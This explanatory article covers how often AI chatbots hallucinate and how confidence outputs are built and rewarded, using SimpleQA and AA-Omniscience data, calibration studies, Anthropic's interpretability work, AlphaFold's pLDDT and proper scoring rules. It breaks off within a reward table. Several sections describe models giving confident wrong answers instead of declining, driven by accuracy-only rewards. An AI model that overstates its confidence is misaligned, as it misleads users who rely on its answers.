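The *Nature* paper then tests four models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, with and without a simple precaution against wrong answers. With the precaution, the model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they disagree. The table gives results per 100 questions. The paper reports the share of right answers and that share minus the share of wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers is the difference between the two figures.

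| Model | Right, no precaution | Wrong, no precaution | Right, with precaution | Wrong, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

With the precaution, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. Most users would accept that exchange. But on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, GPT-5's score would fall from 49 to 42, and the other three models' scores would fall too.

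On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, but more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

All this shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but the experiment doesn't trace any particular model's guessing to a decision its developer made because of a leaderboard. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But developers use scores to choose data and training methods as well as finished models, so the incentive probably has some effect.

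### What later training does to confidence

Even if a base model's probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty, they may no longer do so after the training that turns it into a chatbot. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, using multiple-choice questions from five standard datasets that cover subjects from school science to common misconceptions. Each model had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers recorded the maximum softmax probability behind that choice. They tested two wordings of the instructions.

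The 2024 version covers 14 chat models, and the project later grew to 15 models and included base models as well. Plaut explains that the work was partly motivated by a disagreement, in which some researchers took it as known that language models are well calibrated and others took it as known that they are overconfident. The two groups were talking about different models, since base models are well calibrated and chat models are overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that base models become better calibrated as they become more capable. Across the 14 chat models, however, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the more accurate chat models were not reliably better calibrated.

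Chat models tended to give lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones, and this tendency was stronger in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83. Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, while GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.86. There were exceptions. SOLAR 10.7B, for example, was more accurate than Llama 3 8B (67% against 59%) but had a lower AUROC (0.60 against 0.71).

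Plaut and colleagues conclude that later training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. A plausible reason is that pretraining rewards probabilities that match the text, while rewarding only correct answers gives the model no incentive to keep its probabilities accurate. The remaining information was still enough to improve scores substantially on a version of the task that deducted points for errors. The researchers used just 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence cut-off and had each model decline to answer when its confidence fell below it.

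These models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered with one letter and no reasoning. A current model usually reasons through a problem before it answers, and that reasoning may settle on one option. The model could then give the final letter a probability near 100% whether the option is right or wrong.

### A familiar name

Chatbots decline some questions, so something inside them must determine which ones. Researchers at Anthropic looked for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

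In this model, declining to answer appears to be the default. A user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features more or less automatically. A second group, which responds to names the model has encountered often, suppresses the first. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball because his name activates the second group. When asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, it declines to answer because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features.

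The researchers then artificially activated the "known" features for Michael Batkin, and the model stopped declining and quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the behaviour.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model had no reliable memory of which papers he wrote. Once the default is off, the model has to give some title, so it makes up a plausible one.

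Whether this model answers therefore depends on how familiar the name is, even though the question is about a particular fact. If that holds more widely, the riskiest questions would be those about obscure details of famous people and places, because the name is common in the training text while the detail is rare. Questions about unfamiliar names would be safer, since the model would still decline by default. This would be consistent with the singleton argument, which identifies the facts that will be missing but not when a chatbot will say it doesn't know them.

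The evidence comes from a handful of prompts to one model, and other models may work differently. The researchers studied a simplified stand-in for the model, and said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model can also answer a question when its internal activity indicates that the question has no valid answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on questions with no valid answer. The models' internal activity distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, but the models often failed to say that a problem could not be solved. A confidence output could therefore use information that the answer leaves out.

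### What a hallucination rate divides by

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from a few per cent to over 80%. Much of the spread comes from arithmetic. Every such rate has wrong answers on top of the fraction, but there are at least three choices for the bottom, and they can put the same two models in opposite orders. Here are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA without the precaution, using the figures from Kalai and colleagues:

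| Wrong answers as a share of | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 28% | 30% |
| questions the model answered | 28% | 45% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | 97% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks better than Claude Opus 4.5 in the second row and much worse in the third. Gemini got 71 of 100 questions right and 28 wrong, and declined to answer about one. Claude got 37 right and 30 wrong, and declined to answer 33.

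Each row has its use. The second gives the risk that an answer someone has just received is wrong. The third shows how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't have the answer, which is closest to the question in this section's title. It doesn't measure how often the model lacks the answer, so a model that can answer nearly every question correctly can have a very high rate and still mislead very few people.

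### The newest figures

The most closely watched test of this kind is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its factual questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its hallucination rate follows the third definition, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). Artificial Analysis also reports a net score from −100 to 100, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

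When the test came out in November 2025, only three leading models had a net score above zero. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions, more than the 39% it answered correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic's models did well mainly because of low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because of higher accuracy.

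Results were much better a year later. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between those two figures means that the model got about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered about 9%, so when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

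Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports Carbon's rate as 4.2%, recorded on 7 November, and ranks it best among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Carbon's accuracy must be well below Fable's, however. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon makes so few errors that an accuracy above about 65% would have raised its net score above 64. It must therefore have declined, or only partly answered, at least about a third of the questions.

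The table makes these results comparable. Its last column, calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate, shows wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Date | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026, v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
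| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 45–65% | 4.2% | about 2% |

The last two rows come from a harder set of questions than the first three, so they probably understate the progress. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, but its 86% hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's. It was wrong less often overall because it could answer more questions correctly, and it was no more likely to decline when it didn't have the answer.

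People often misread these rates as shares of all questions. Voss writes that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but it hallucinates on only about half that share of all questions. The blog Live in the Future divided GPT-5.5's 86% rate by its 57% accuracy and concluded that the model gives 1.51 false answers for each correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions falsely, which is about 0.65 false answers for each correct one.

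A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy. In June 2026 the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Carbon's result is more impressive than MiniCPM5's when accuracy is taken into account.

For someone who wants to know when to trust an answer, the choice between Carbon and Fable depends on how much harm an error would do. Roughly 13% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with at most about 5% of Carbon's. But Fable answers many questions that Carbon does not, so a user who can check the answers might well prefer it.

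### Questions that have no answer

Tests like SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask questions that have a correct answer. Users also ask questions that have none, or that leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of such questions. Some rest on a false premise, some are too vague to answer, and some concern things that nobody knows. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model does not give a definite answer. A low score means that the model often gives one anyway, but the measure doesn't count needless refusals of ordinary questions.

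The researchers tested 20 leading models of mid-2025 and found that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in reasoning were worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training concentrates on. The exam argument would predict this, because reasoning training usually rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, and every problem in the training set has one. The result doesn't prove that explanation, and it predates the models in the table above.

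OpenAI ran a cruder test for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. It took questions about charts from a benchmark called CharXiv and removed the charts. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The choice of denominator doesn't affect these rates, because every answer is wrong. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning does not make this behavior unavoidable. Three months later, however, GPT-5 had the 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so its improvement at detecting missing images did not carry over to detecting when it lacked a fact.

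A model can easily detect a missing picture by checking its input, but to detect a missing fact it has to assess its own memory. A confidence output may pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a developer would need to run both.

### Everyday questions

Benchmark questions are deliberately hard, so their error rates don't transfer to ordinary use. A recent study in *BMJ Open* came closer to what people ask by putting 250 medical questions to five popular chatbots. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reported that half the answers were somewhat or highly problematic. That 50% is not a hallucination rate in any of the senses above, because "problematic" includes incomplete answers as well as false ones. Yet the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions.

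Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria. One includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, and another includes whether it recognises that its information may be out of date.

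Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But certain errors recurred. Some chatbots gave old figures or policies as current, and several described a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. They stated these answers confidently, when a caveat such as "in England" or "as of last year" would have made them acceptable.

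Breaking news is even harder for chatbots. In August 2026, Full Fact listed false statements that chatbots had made about images and claims then circulating online. It had earlier found that Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

By repeating its questions daily, Full Fact also found a handful of cases in which a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question. Someone who asks only once gets one of those answers, with no sign that the next day's might be different.

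## How can a separate confidence output be built?

Developers usually build a confidence output by training it on a record of the system's own right and wrong answers. The steps are much the same for an image classifier and a chatbot:

1. Run the trained system on cases whose correct answers are known.
2. Mark each of its answers 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a second output to predict the mark from the input, the answer or the system's internal activity.
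4. Test the second output on cases that played no part in the first three steps.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives its top label 95% on every photograph. A developer runs it on 200 labelled photographs, half of them sharp and half blurred, and it gets 95 of the sharp ones and 60 of the blurred ones right. The second output sees only whether a photograph is blurred, and it produces a confidence *c*. For an answer with mark *a*, the usual loss is

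−*a* log *c* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *c*).

This is the cross-entropy loss again, with "right" and "wrong" as the two labels. If *c* starts at 0.95 for every photograph, the loss is 0.05 for each right answer and 3.00 for each wrong one.

Training adjusts a score, which a formula converts to a value between 0 and 1. Each answer pushes the score up or down by *a* − *c*. Among the blurred photographs, the 60 right answers push it up by 0.05 each, a total of 3, and the 40 wrong answers push it down by 0.95 each, a total of 38. The score therefore falls until the pushes balance at *c* = 0.6, the classifier's success rate on blurred photographs. For the sharp photographs, the pushes already balance at 0.95. The average loss over all 200 photographs drops from 0.71 to 0.44.

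On new photographs with the same success rates, this output would be calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the classifier's constant 95%. But the output can detect only blur, so a sharp photograph of an animal the classifier has never encountered would still get 0.95.

Squared error, (*c* − *a*)², is a common alternative, and its average is lowest at the same value of *c* as cross-entropy. Damani and colleagues trained a confidence model with each loss and got similar results on questions like those in training, with AUROCs of 0.66 for cross-entropy and 0.65 for squared error.

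### A branch on the same network

One early design, ConfidNet, adds a branch to an existing image classifier. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, froze a trained classifier and fed the activations of its second-to-last layer through five more layers to produce a single confidence score. They then gave the branch its own copy of the classifier's earlier layers and trained that copy a little further, which left the original classifier's answers unchanged.

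ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, instead of a 0 or 1 for whether the classifier was right. If the classifier gives "cat" 98% and "dog" 1% on a photograph of a dog, the target is 0.01. If it gives "cat" 55% and "dog" 40%, the target is 0.40. A 0-or-1 target would be 0 in both cases. The graded targets carry more information, which helps when there are few errors to learn from.

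The drawback is that ConfidNet's number is not the probability that the answer is right. If the correct label has a probability above 50%, no other label can beat it, so when ConfidNet accurately predicts 0.55 for the correct label, the answer is certainly right. The number can be used to rank answers, but a developer would have to recalibrate it before anyone read it as the chance of being right.

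ConfidNet ranked answers better than the maximum softmax probability on all six combinations of dataset and network, but often only slightly. AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. The gain was largest for a very simple classifier of handwritten digits, where average precision rose from 38% to 57%. Average precision is the share of flagged answers that are errors, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs.

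A practical problem in the same experiments was that a good classifier makes few mistakes for ConfidNet to learn from. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 96% of its own training photographs and 66% of held-out ones, so its results on the training photographs overstate its accuracy on new ones. Held-out photographs give a fairer measure, but the classifier has to get enough of them wrong. Training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data barely changed its average precision on CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 57% to 33% for the simple digit classifier.

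### Probes, graders and written percentages

For a language model, the cheapest trained design is a linear probe. As the model processes a question and answer, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squashes the total:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The language model doesn't change, and the extra computation is negligible. However, a probe can only use information that a weighted sum can extract, so the model's activity may contain a useful signal even if the probe scores poorly.

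A grader is a second language model that reads the question and the first model's answer, including any written reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer is right. It can do much more with the text than a probe, but it requires training and running another large model. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the grader and the model it graded both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

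The table compares these designs with two signals that need no confidence training. Within each column, all four methods score the same answers, and the questions resemble those used in training.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC, factual questions | AUROC, maths | Brier score, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
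| Percentage the model writes, untrained | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The grader beat the probe on both kinds of question. The probability of the answer's words was the best signal for ranking factual answers but was nearly useless in maths, probably because the answer is usually fixed by the end of the model's reasoning.

The most convenient design is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage, because this works through an ordinary chat window and needs no access to the model's internals. Without training, however, these percentages are also the least informative confidence output. Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, and more than doubled the length of the output. Developers can improve the percentages by training the model on its own success rates, or by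 rewarding honest confidence during reinforcement learning.

### Before the answer and after it

A confidence output can also make its estimate either before or after the model answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied both in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the estimated probability that an answer already given is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it tries.

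P(True) needs no extra training. The model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer again with the options "True" and "False". The probability it gives "True" is its confidence. With no examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples made them much better calibrated. Including five of the model's own attempts at the question also helped, though less on long answers such as computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

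A model had more difficulty judging its own answers than judging a smaller model's. A model's mistakes tend to be answers it rates as plausible, which is a reason to prefer a different model as the grader when one is available.

P(IK) follows the training recipe. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and marked them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the loss was lowest at a confidence of two-thirds. They added a new output to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels. (They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain.)

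On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions had included no source material. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

The output trained only on trivia performed unevenly on other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, where its confidence was low for nearly every passage. Adding arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming problems to the training data raised these figures to 0.99 and 0.85.

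P(IK) measures how often the model succeeds, which isn't always the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with an example. A model asked to name a composite number (one that is neither 1 nor a prime) between 1 and 100 can pick at random and be right about three-quarters of the time.

P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, the team trained P(IK) outputs for two models with the same design but different pretraining data, and compared them on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A could answer and 41% on those that only B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B could answer and 41% on those that only A could answer. The outputs therefore contained some information about the particular model, but gaps of 5 and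 7 points are small.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested confidence estimates made before answering, using ten newer models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the percentages the models wrote were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After the researchers trained each model together with a probe, the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of training. But on the science and medical topics, the trained confidence usually followed how consistently a model chose the same answer more closely than it followed accuracy, so a wrong answer chosen consistently could still get high confidence.

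If a system estimates its confidence before answering, it can send a hard question to a stronger model or a person without first trying to answer it. An estimate made after answering can take account of what the answer contains, such as a visible algebra mistake.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

Scientists already rely on a trained confidence output in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of building blocks called residues, and AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT ("predicted local distance difference test").

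Biologists can run the underlying test once an experiment has determined the real structure. According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, the test compares the real and predicted distances between pairs of atoms that are within 15 ångströms (Å) of each other in the real structure. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The score is the average of four shares: the shares of distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If two atoms are 10 Å apart in reality and 11.5 Å apart in the prediction, the error is 1.5 Å, so the pair passes at 2 and 4 Å, fails at 0.5 and 1 Å, and counts as half.

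A small network computes pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score for each residue, from AlphaFold's final activations. DeepMind trained this network on proteins with known structures, using the measured accuracy of AlphaFold's prediction at each residue as the target. This avoids ConfidNet's problem of having too few errors to learn from, because every residue provides a graded accuracy score.

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the average pLDDT of a protein chain had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual test result, over 10,795 chains whose structures were newer than the training data. The line of best fit was

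actual result = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so chains with a score of 80 averaged about 79 on the test. The score was therefore nearly unbiased, although individual chains could be well above or below the line. For single residues, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, found a correlation of 0.73 over 2.76 million residues.

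Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), an independent group, checked how the scores relate to errors in distance. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, they laid predictions over recently determined crystal structures and measured how far the central carbon atom of each residue was from its real position.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
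| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The scores sort the residues well, but a 10% rate of large errors is high for AlphaFold's "very high" confidence category. When experimenters determine the same structure twice from different crystal forms, only 5% of residues differ by more than 2 Å.

Some of the large errors are in how distant parts of a protein are positioned relative to each other, which pLDDT does not measure because its test uses only short distances. Two halves of a protein can each be correct while their relative positions are wrong. Laying the whole predicted structure over the actual one counts this as an error. AlphaFold has a separate output that estimates the accuracy of the whole chain, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual accuracy.

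A low score can also have more than one cause. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, so there is no single structure to predict. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that low pLDDT identified such stretches with an AUROC of 0.897, about as well as the best specialised tools. A biologist therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether AlphaFold has failed or the protein has no fixed structure there.

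Indirect evidence suggests that this kind of score is lower for unfamiliar proteins. *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins* applied three structure predictors to proteins with no known relatives, and all three gave uniformly low scores. Nobody has determined the real structures, so the study could not measure the errors. But the three predicted structures differed more when the scores were lower, which suggests that the low scores were justified.

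### Signals that need no marked answers

Developers can also measure confidence without training a new output by using the maximum softmax probability, which the system already computes. A simple correction sometimes makes this probability much more useful. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities from chat-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing the underlying scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

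An ensemble also provides a measure of disagreement. Suppose two networks classify the same photograph, and one gives "cat" a probability of 99% while the other gives it 1%. Their average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%. Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, can distinguish the two cases. The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate networks. It is 0.92 bits for the networks that disagree and 0 for those that both give 50%. A large value suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, while a value of zero with a 50% average is what one would expect for a coin flip. However, the disagreement is also zero if the networks all make the same mistake.

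Training several networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with one network by randomly switching off some of its internal units on each run and combining the outputs. In Corbière and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it matched ConfidNet with an AUROC of 0.921, but on photographs of house numbers it did slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability.

For language models, confidence can be estimated by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Comparing the exact wording can overstate the variation, because "1912" and "It opened in 1912" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. If six of ten differently worded answers mean 1912 and four mean 1915, the entropy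 is 3.32 bits over the wordings but only 0.97 bits over the meanings. If all ten mean 1912, the entropy over the meanings is zero. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations.

Semantic entropy catches answers that a model makes up differently each time, such as a random birthday. It misses a mistake that the model repeats, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. It also requires several full answers to each question, plus a model to compare their meanings.

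Distance from the training data can show that an input is unlike the examples a system learned from. *Confidence in ML models* gives the example of a dog detector that was trained on pugs, tested on bulldogs and then used to find huskies. The detector may still output a firm "dog" or "no dog" for a husky, but the distance would be large.

The main difficulty is choosing a distance that reflects the relevant differences between inputs. Corbière and colleagues tested Trust Score, which compares an input's distance to training examples of the predicted label with its distance to the nearest other label. It beat the maximum softmax probability on the simple digit classifier but did worse on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.915. One likely reason is that distances become less informative when each input consists of many numbers.

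For text, Yax and colleagues used another model to turn each question into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings. They then measured the average distance from a question to its 100 nearest training questions. Such a measure can warn that a question is unlike those used to train the confidence output. It would miss the outdated answer about the Pope, because the question itself is familiar.

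### Uncertainty in the weights

An ensemble samples only a few of the networks that would fit the training data. In principle, one could measure how much the predictions vary across every plausible setting of a network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but this is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026), an October preprint, proposes an approximation that starts from a trained network.

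The method looks for directions in which a small change to the weights would raise the training loss most sharply. Along each one, it treats the weights as uncertain, with variance

1 / (*βλ* + 1/*s*²),

where *λ* is how sharply the loss curves upward, *s*² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and *β* sets how much the data count. The method then draws random weights from this distribution, runs the network with each draw, and uses the spread of the predictions as an error bar. It adds directions one at a time until the 90% error bars contain at least 90% of the true values in a held-out set.

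Edeling and Coveney's main finding is that their method needs far fewer directions if *β* is not multiplied by the number of training examples, as it would be in standard Bayesian statistics. If *λ* and *s*² are both 1 and *β* is 100, the standard deviation is about 0.10 without the multiplication, but 0.003 with it when there are 1,000 examples. The error bars then become too narrow, and the method has to add many more directions, which can distort the predictions. In a test on the strength of concrete mixtures, with a network of about a million weights, their version reached 90% coverage with three directions, while the standard version reached about 60% with 50.

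These results are promising for keeping computation low, but the evidence that the method is reliable is still thin. The researchers chose the number of directions to reach 90% coverage on the same held-out data they used to report coverage, so reaching the target is not an independent test. In an example with a simple curve, their results were essentially unchanged when the training data grew from 50 points to 1,000, so the width of the error bars may depend little on how much evidence the network has. The preprint also applies the method to a language model for molecules, but Highfield (2026) notes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that it detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

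### Costs and labels compared

In the table, "marked answers" are the system's own answers with a record of whether each was right.

| Signal | Extra cost for each answer | Labels needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch (ConfidNet) | Small, or about one more run with its own copied layers | Correct labels for the classifier's inputs | The classifier's probability for the correct label |
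| Linear probe | Almost none | Marked answers | Chance of being right, as far as a weighted sum can extract it |
| Grader | A run of a second large model | Marked answers | Chance that this answer is right |
| P(IK) | One run before answering | Several marked answers per question | Share of attempts that would succeed |
| P(True) | One short run after answering | None, or a few examples for the prompt | Probability the model gives to "True" |
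| Written percentage | A few words, or more with an analysis | None, or marked answers if trained | Little without training |
| Maximum softmax probability | None | None, or a small set for rescaling | How far the top score is above the others |
| Ensemble | One run per network, plus training each one | None beyond the original training set | Disagreement between networks that fit the same data |
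| Semantic entropy | Several full answers and a comparison of meanings | None | Spread of the answers' meanings |
| Distance | A search through the training data | None, or the original labels for Trust Score | Unfamiliarity of the input |
| Weight uncertainty | Many runs, plus one set-up calculation | A held-out labelled set | Variation across plausible weights |

Developers can feed several of these signals into one small trained output. Training it on answers marked right or wrong sets the weight of each signal and converts a distance or an entropy, which can't be read directly as a percentage, into an estimated chance of being right.

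## What reward makes a system report its confidence truthfully?

A language model can state its confidence along with its answer, and reinforcement learning can reward it for both. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the model states 5% confidence or 100%. This reward gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

### Rewards that teach overconfidence

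The 1-or-0 reward also distorts the probabilities behind the answer. Suppose that for some type of question, option A is right 70% of the time and option B is right 30% of the time. If a model picks A with probability *x* and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.3 + 0.4*x*, which is highest at *x* = 1. Training therefore moves the model towards picking A every time, and anyone who reads *x* as its confidence in A will see 100% instead of the correct 70%.

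*SanSi* (2026) trains a model to choose among listed options and corrects this by subtracting from the reward the probability the model gave to its chosen option. If the model picks A with probability 90%, A earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training shifts probability from A to B. The shift stops when A's probability reaches 70%, where both options earn zero on average. In each of three training runs, this reward gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than supervised training (0.076 against 0.093 on average), with about the same accuracy.

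That method needs a short list of options with a probability for each. A model that reasons at length and then writes a free-form answer has no such list, so the reward has to score the written confidence, *q*, against the outcome. If the reward is *q* for a right answer and 1 − *q* for a wrong one, the model again does best by reporting 100% confidence in any answer it thinks is more likely right than wrong. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when *q* is 100%.

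### Proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules, under which honest confidence gets the best expected score, remove this incentive to exaggerate. The Brier score is one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right-hand side does not depend on the report. The second is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. At *p* = 0.6, reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.40.

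The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, the same formula as the cross-entropy loss. The two rules differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still just under its maximum of 1, but the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, doubles to 9.2.

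Damani and colleagues point out that once a model has answered a question with a fixed solution, the answer is either right or wrong. The "true probability" that it is right therefore describes what the model can tell from the information and computation it has. If the model can't distinguish between 100 answers and 60 of them are right, the best it can do is report 60% for each.

A proper scoring rule on its own rewards a model for reporting its confidence truthfully, however bad its answer is. A model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence.

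### One reward for both

Damani and colleagues at MIT combined the two goals in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the system's confidence, *q*. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². The last column below is for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

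| Confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
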